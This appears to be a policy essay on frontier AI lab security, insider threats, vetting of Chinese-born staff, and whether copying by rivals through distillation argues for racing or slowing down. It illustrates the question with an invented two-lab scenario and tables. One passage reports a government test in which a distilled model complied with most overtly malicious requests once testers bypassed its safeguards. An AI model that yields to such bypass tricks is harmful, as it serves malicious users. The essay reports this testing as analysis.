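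Better defences are much less certain to stop a major state. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level 5, which it defined only as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop top-priority operations. Some of its experts thought level 3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Governments have lost secrets too. Hackers stole 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and a manager at a defence contractor sold hacking tools to a Russian broker.

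Security can be worthwhile even if it only makes theft slower, more expensive or easier to detect. Aschenbrenner argued that China had not yet made AI its top target, so labs only had to stay ahead of the effort China was making at the time. That is a good reason to reach level 3 quickly and begin the slowest parts of levels 4 and 5, but a weaker reason to accept every level 5 restriction now.

### What stronger security would cost

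According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 1 and 2 have little effect on daily work, and level 3 causes noticeable friction. At level 4, employees might have to report personal relationships, take compulsory holidays so that colleagues can spot irregularities, and submit publications for review. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, which is a particular problem in AI because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that these measures were expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.

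Aschenbrenner answered that America would do better to work at 90 per cent speed and keep its whole lead than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. He is right if labs without strict security would lose everything. But if they would lose only some of their secrets, and rivals could use only some of those, a 10 per cent slowdown might reduce America's lead more than the thefts it prevented would have. He also argued that a rushed crackdown later would slow the labs more than gradual improvements now. This argument is more convincing, because secure buildings and reliable chip supplies take years to prepare whatever the size of the threat.

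The post *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security good enough to stop states would slow safety research "a lot", along with work on more capable models. Safety researchers often need to examine weights directly, which strict limits on access would make harder.

Secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to find out what a lab is doing. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were already trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner involved a document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Rules against leaks can therefore penalize people who raise safety concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers at level 2, so they evidently consider it compatible with security. Labs could also give vetted auditors full access and publish their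 conclusions without the technical details. The December ratings were conclusions of this kind, but the public learned of them only because someone told a newspaper.

Aschenbrenner used a historical example to argue for secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists then made a mistake in their own measurements and turned to heavy water, which set back their reactor work. But Szilard's success depended on the Germans not finding the answer themselves. An American lab can count much less on its Chinese rivals not doing so, because several strong Chinese labs are working on similar problems and publishing many of their methods.

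Government help would bring the labs closer to the state. Aschenbrenner cited a security expert who thought that if China made stealing AGI weights a top priority, only something like a government project could reduce its chance of success below 10 per cent. Such a project could vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. This is a serious objection to putting AI research under military control, but it hardly applies to protecting a staff forum from hackers.

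Much of the help that experts want would not require a government project. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked security priorities. They put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents second. They also wanted public money for protections that no single company could justify commercially. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests labs' security and could profit from some of the recommendations. The authors disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias.

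### Suspicion of Chinese-born staff

Stricter vetting would most affect researchers born in China. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born and that "a pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris write that Chinese intelligence pressures ethnic Chinese people abroad, including some American citizens, by threatening their relatives' careers, medical care or freedom. They want a national project to examine where researchers' families live and where they have travelled, to monitor staff continuously, and to let labs dismiss people over background checks without fear of a lawsuit.

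If the Chinese government does use such threats, employees with family in China are at greater risk through no fault of their own. But the public incidents provide little evidence that anyone at an American lab has given up secrets this way. Ding wanted money and a company of his own. A lab that watched mainly its Chinese-born staff would have missed both the defence contractor's manager, who was Australian, and Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car programme and had no reported link to China.

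The China Initiative shows what can happen when investigators start from ties to China. The US Justice Department ran the programme from 2018 to 2022 to fight Chinese economic espionage. According to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021), the authorities arrested at least 16 academic scientists under it. Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first to go on trial. Prosecutors accused him of fraud, saying he had hidden work for a Beijing university while doing research for NASA.

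The FBI admitted at the trial that it had put Hu under surveillance for two years after he refused to spy for the United States. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA. By then the university had cut ties with him. His case shows how badly mistaken suspicion can damage a career, but it provides little evidence about the risk of theft at AI labs, because nobody had charged him with stealing a secret.

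Ding's judge, Vince Chhabria, similarly suspected that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, Law360 reported. He said this before the trial and made no finding of bias. The theft charges would probably have been reasonable whatever the country, because Ding copied so much and prosecutors had also charged Levandowski. The suspicion applies better to the espionage charges, which Chhabria later threw out.

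It is unclear how many researchers such cases have driven away. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, writes that failed prosecutions and research-security rules have strained relations with Asian American researchers. There seems to be no public count of Chinese-born staff who have left American AI labs because they felt under suspicion. People also leave for better pay, family or visa reasons, so a rise in departures would not show that suspicion was the cause. The potential loss is large, though, because by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Knight told the New York Times that OpenAI needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to manage the risks of hiring them.

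Labs can reduce the risk from insiders a good deal without asking where anyone was born. Clipboard controls, compartments and alerts for unusual uploads apply to every employee, and they are the measures most likely to have caught Ding. Foreign ties are harder to ignore at level 5, because government clearances take foreign relatives and travel into account. Harris and Harris suggest expanding a programme that already lets US national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access to secret work. That would give researchers without American citizenship a way to get access, although those with family in China could still find it much harder to qualify.

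## Whether copying by rivals is a reason to speed up or to slow down

Copying by rivals can lead people to opposite conclusions about how fast American labs should build AI. One argument is that the leader must go faster because its lead is shrinking. Another is that it should block the copying and spend the longer lead on safety. A third is that it can slow down without falling behind, because a rival that copies it will slow down too. If rivals really depend on copying, going faster is the hardest of these to defend. The case for blocking or slowing depends on how long that dependence would last and what American labs would do with the extra time.

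### An invented contest between two labs

Suppose a lab called Larkfield is 18 months away from a model that can do AI research without human help. A Chinese rival would reach that milestone in month 30 working alone, but could reach it in month 24 by copying Larkfield's models, which would cut Larkfield's lead from 12 months to 6.

Suppose also that copying keeps the rival six months behind however fast Larkfield goes, and that the rival's own research would get it to the milestone in month 30 without copying. The rival then arrives six months after Larkfield or in month 30, whichever is sooner.

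| What Larkfield does | Larkfield arrives | Rival arrives | Lead | Time for safety work before the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace while the rival copies | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months | No change |
| Goes faster while the rival copies | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months | 6 months less |
| Blocks the copying and keeps its pace | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months | No change |
| Blocks the copying and spends 6 months on safety | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 6 months more |
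| Slows down by 6 months while the rival copies | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 6 months more |

### Going faster to keep the lead

The argument for speeding up assumes that copying shrinks the lead, that the lead matters a great deal, and that going faster would win it back. Its supporters seldom state all three assumptions. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump against him. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. David Sacks's earlier case for speed relied on how good DeepSeek's R1 was, not on copying.

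The weakest premise is that speeding up would win back the lead. In the example, Larkfield works 50% faster and reaches the milestone in month 12 instead of month 18. The rival copies the better models and arrives in month 18, still six months behind. Larkfield's models would be further ahead at any given moment, because six months at the higher speed produce as much progress as nine did before. But Larkfield has six months less to prepare for the milestone, and its rival also reaches it six months sooner.

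Speeding up would help Larkfield more if the rival had already learned what it needed from copying and now progressed at its own pace. The rival would then arrive in month 24 whatever Larkfield did, and Larkfield would have a 12-month lead. So the argument for speed is strongest when rivals no longer depend on copying, which is a problem for anyone who cites copying as the reason to speed up.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how much the lead matters. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Chinese leaders responded by racing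 harder, as other critics of race framing fear, the United States could shrink its own lead by speeding up.

### Blocking the copying to buy time

The argument for blocking rivals from copying needs more premises. Labs and governments must be able to stop the copying, stopping it must lengthen the lead, labs must spend the added time on safety, and that time must be long enough to make a difference.

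Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company fears that if the two countries were nearly tied, labs would rush out models without proper safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on AI safety if America were well ahead.

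Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By his estimate, copying has halved the lead, as it does in the example. The article gives no calculation for the larger figure, and Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time.

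The premise that the extra time would be spent on safety is largely missing from the May paper. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and American labs are releasing much more powerful models. The lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but no lab uses it to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By Chhabra's figures, stopping distillation would have added only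 six to nine months to the lead, so that alone would probably not provide the time Amodei wants.

Safety is also a reason to block copying, regardless of pace. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models approach the abilities of the best American ones but lack comparable safeguards. A US government testing centre found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That is a good reason to worry about the spread of such models, though DeepSeek could have added better safeguards whatever method it used to train R1.

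### Slowing a rival by slowing down

The argument for slowing down assumes that rivals depend on copying. They can copy only what the leader has already built, so a slower leader means slower rivals, and slowing down shrinks the lead less than race framing suggests. In the example, Larkfield can take six extra months and lose none of its lead, the same result as if it had blocked the copying and spent six months on safety. Blocking helps more if Larkfield delays by only two months, because its lead is then ten months with blocking and six without.

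Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument in full. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close when he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objecting that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) leads others to race too. Both describe competition in general, which can speed up a rival even if it never copies a model's answers.

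Accusers who stress how much Chinese companies rely on copying strengthen the case for slowing down. If distillation is the "core" of those companies' strategy, as three US agencies wrote in September, a joint American slowdown should hold them back considerably. Chinese officials who credit self-reliance for their country's progress imply that China would continue at much the same speed.

The rival's own research limits how long Larkfield can delay and still stay ahead. Beyond six months, each month of delay shortens Larkfield's lead by a month, and with a 12-month delay the two labs arrive together. Larkfield has less room to delay if the rival keeps what it has already gained from copying and no longer needs Larkfield's newest models. The rival then arrives in month 24 even if Larkfield slows down, so a six-month delay eliminates the lead.

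A single lab also can't set the pace. The September advisory listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so if one company slowed down, a distiller could switch to another that hadn't. The American labs would have to slow down together, and Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.

Distillers slow down when they have no new models to query. A lab could therefore lengthen its lead without slowing its own research by keeping its best model off the market and continuing to use it internally. This wouldn't stop someone who steals the model's files. Amodei wants companies to assess models from the start of training or internal use, partly because, as Parekh explains, thieves can take an unreleased model as easily as a released one.

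### Two assumptions that change the answer

In the next table, a rival that loses access to Larkfield's models invests more in its own research and saves four months, reaching the milestone in month 26. The last column uses the original rival, but Larkfield spends the time intended for safety work on making its models more capable.

| Larkfield's plan | Original result | Cut-off rival invests more | Larkfield spends the time on capability |
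|---|---|---|---|
| Go faster | 6-month lead, 6 months less for safety | No change | No change |
| Block the copying and spend 6 months on safety | 6-month lead, 6 months more for safety | 2-month lead, 6 months more for safety | 12-month lead, no extra safety work |
| Slow down by 6 months without blocking | 6-month lead, 6 months more for safety | No change, because nobody cut the rival off | 6-month lead, no extra safety work |

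If the rival saved six months through its own investment, blocking would gain nothing. If it saved more than six, blocking would backfire.

Some Chinese commentators, including Hu Qimu and the scholars at Fudan University, expect American restrictions in general to prompt this kind of investment. Anthropic's May paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. If he is right, a lab that could no longer use distillation would have a strong reason to invest in its own.

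Anthropic responds to the same worry about chip controls by arguing that better training methods can't replace chips, because finding those methods takes many experiments that need computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that a Chinese lab could quickly make up the whole difference. The argument is weaker for data, since a company can pay people to write and check examples without using many chips. No one has published an estimate of how much time a cut-off lab could recover.

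It is also uncertain whether American labs would spend extra time on safety. A week after Amodei's September essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out a few days later. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should set its own pace and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. McQue's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that critics say this will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

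A company's lead may also be much shorter than its country's. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to "burn its lead" on alignment research. The writer expects that lead to be less than a month, presumably over other American labs. If so, Anthropic can't pause on its own for the full six to nine months of America's lead over China, because an American competitor would overtake it long before a Chinese one did.

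### Amodei's November proposals and the replies

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would slow all American frontier labs at once. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
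- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees.
- Labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- An agency could hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last proposal would make lab security a condition of going ahead, so a company that had neglected security might have to stop and catch up. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

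Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, he answers the objection about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass three bills to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. His position is a version of the argument for blocking, but it relies mainly on restricting chips.

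Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed most of the proposals but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

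Lifland's group also modelled how much delay the measures would cause. A 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day version continued throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

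Together with Chhabra's figures, they suggest that American labs could adopt the waiting period and probably stay ahead even without blocking any copying. Even the five-month delay is shorter than a lead of six to nine months, and rivals that copy would lose some time too. That delay would leave little room for a longer one, so the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland depends mostly on how much time safety research needs, which nobody can measure yet. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could help greatly, while Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

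The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Parekh reports that OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on superintelligence a few hours later and disclosed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. But they proposed no government role or means of enforcement. Without those, each lab has to trust that the others won't use its pause to overtake it.

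### What is known about the deciding facts

The size of the lead is fairly well established. Epoch AI's average of seven months falls within Chhabra's range, and Chan also told Congress that Chinese models trailed by several months or more. It is much less certain how much copying has reduced the lead, because Chhabra's figure is one executive's estimate. Seven months earlier, Chhabra (2025) had told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If chips matter more than copying, neither blocking distillation nor slowing down would hold China back as much as the example suggests.

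Labs can apparently make copying much harder. In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), the reduction applies to Claude's reasoning, which distillers want most. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8 per cent. A distiller who gets only the summaries therefore loses less than nine points, but the report does not give the model's score before distillation, which would show how much it learned from Claude in either case.

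Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, and warned that they could move to less protected models. Its defences will therefore do much less to slow Chinese labs unless other American companies adopt similar ones and accept a similar loss of revenue.

If they do, the results would be a useful test of how much Chinese labs depend on copying. New Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year if the labs depend on it heavily, and keep pace if they don't or if they make up for the loss with their own research. Researchers would have to allow for changes in China's supply of chips, which could produce the same pattern.

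China's response to an American slowdown is the hardest thing to predict. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, but an agreement to report accidents is much easier to reach than one to build AI more slowly. Trying Lifland's proposal to pause and negotiate would provide the most direct evidence of how China would respond, but it would be risky if Chinese labs need American models less than their accusers say.
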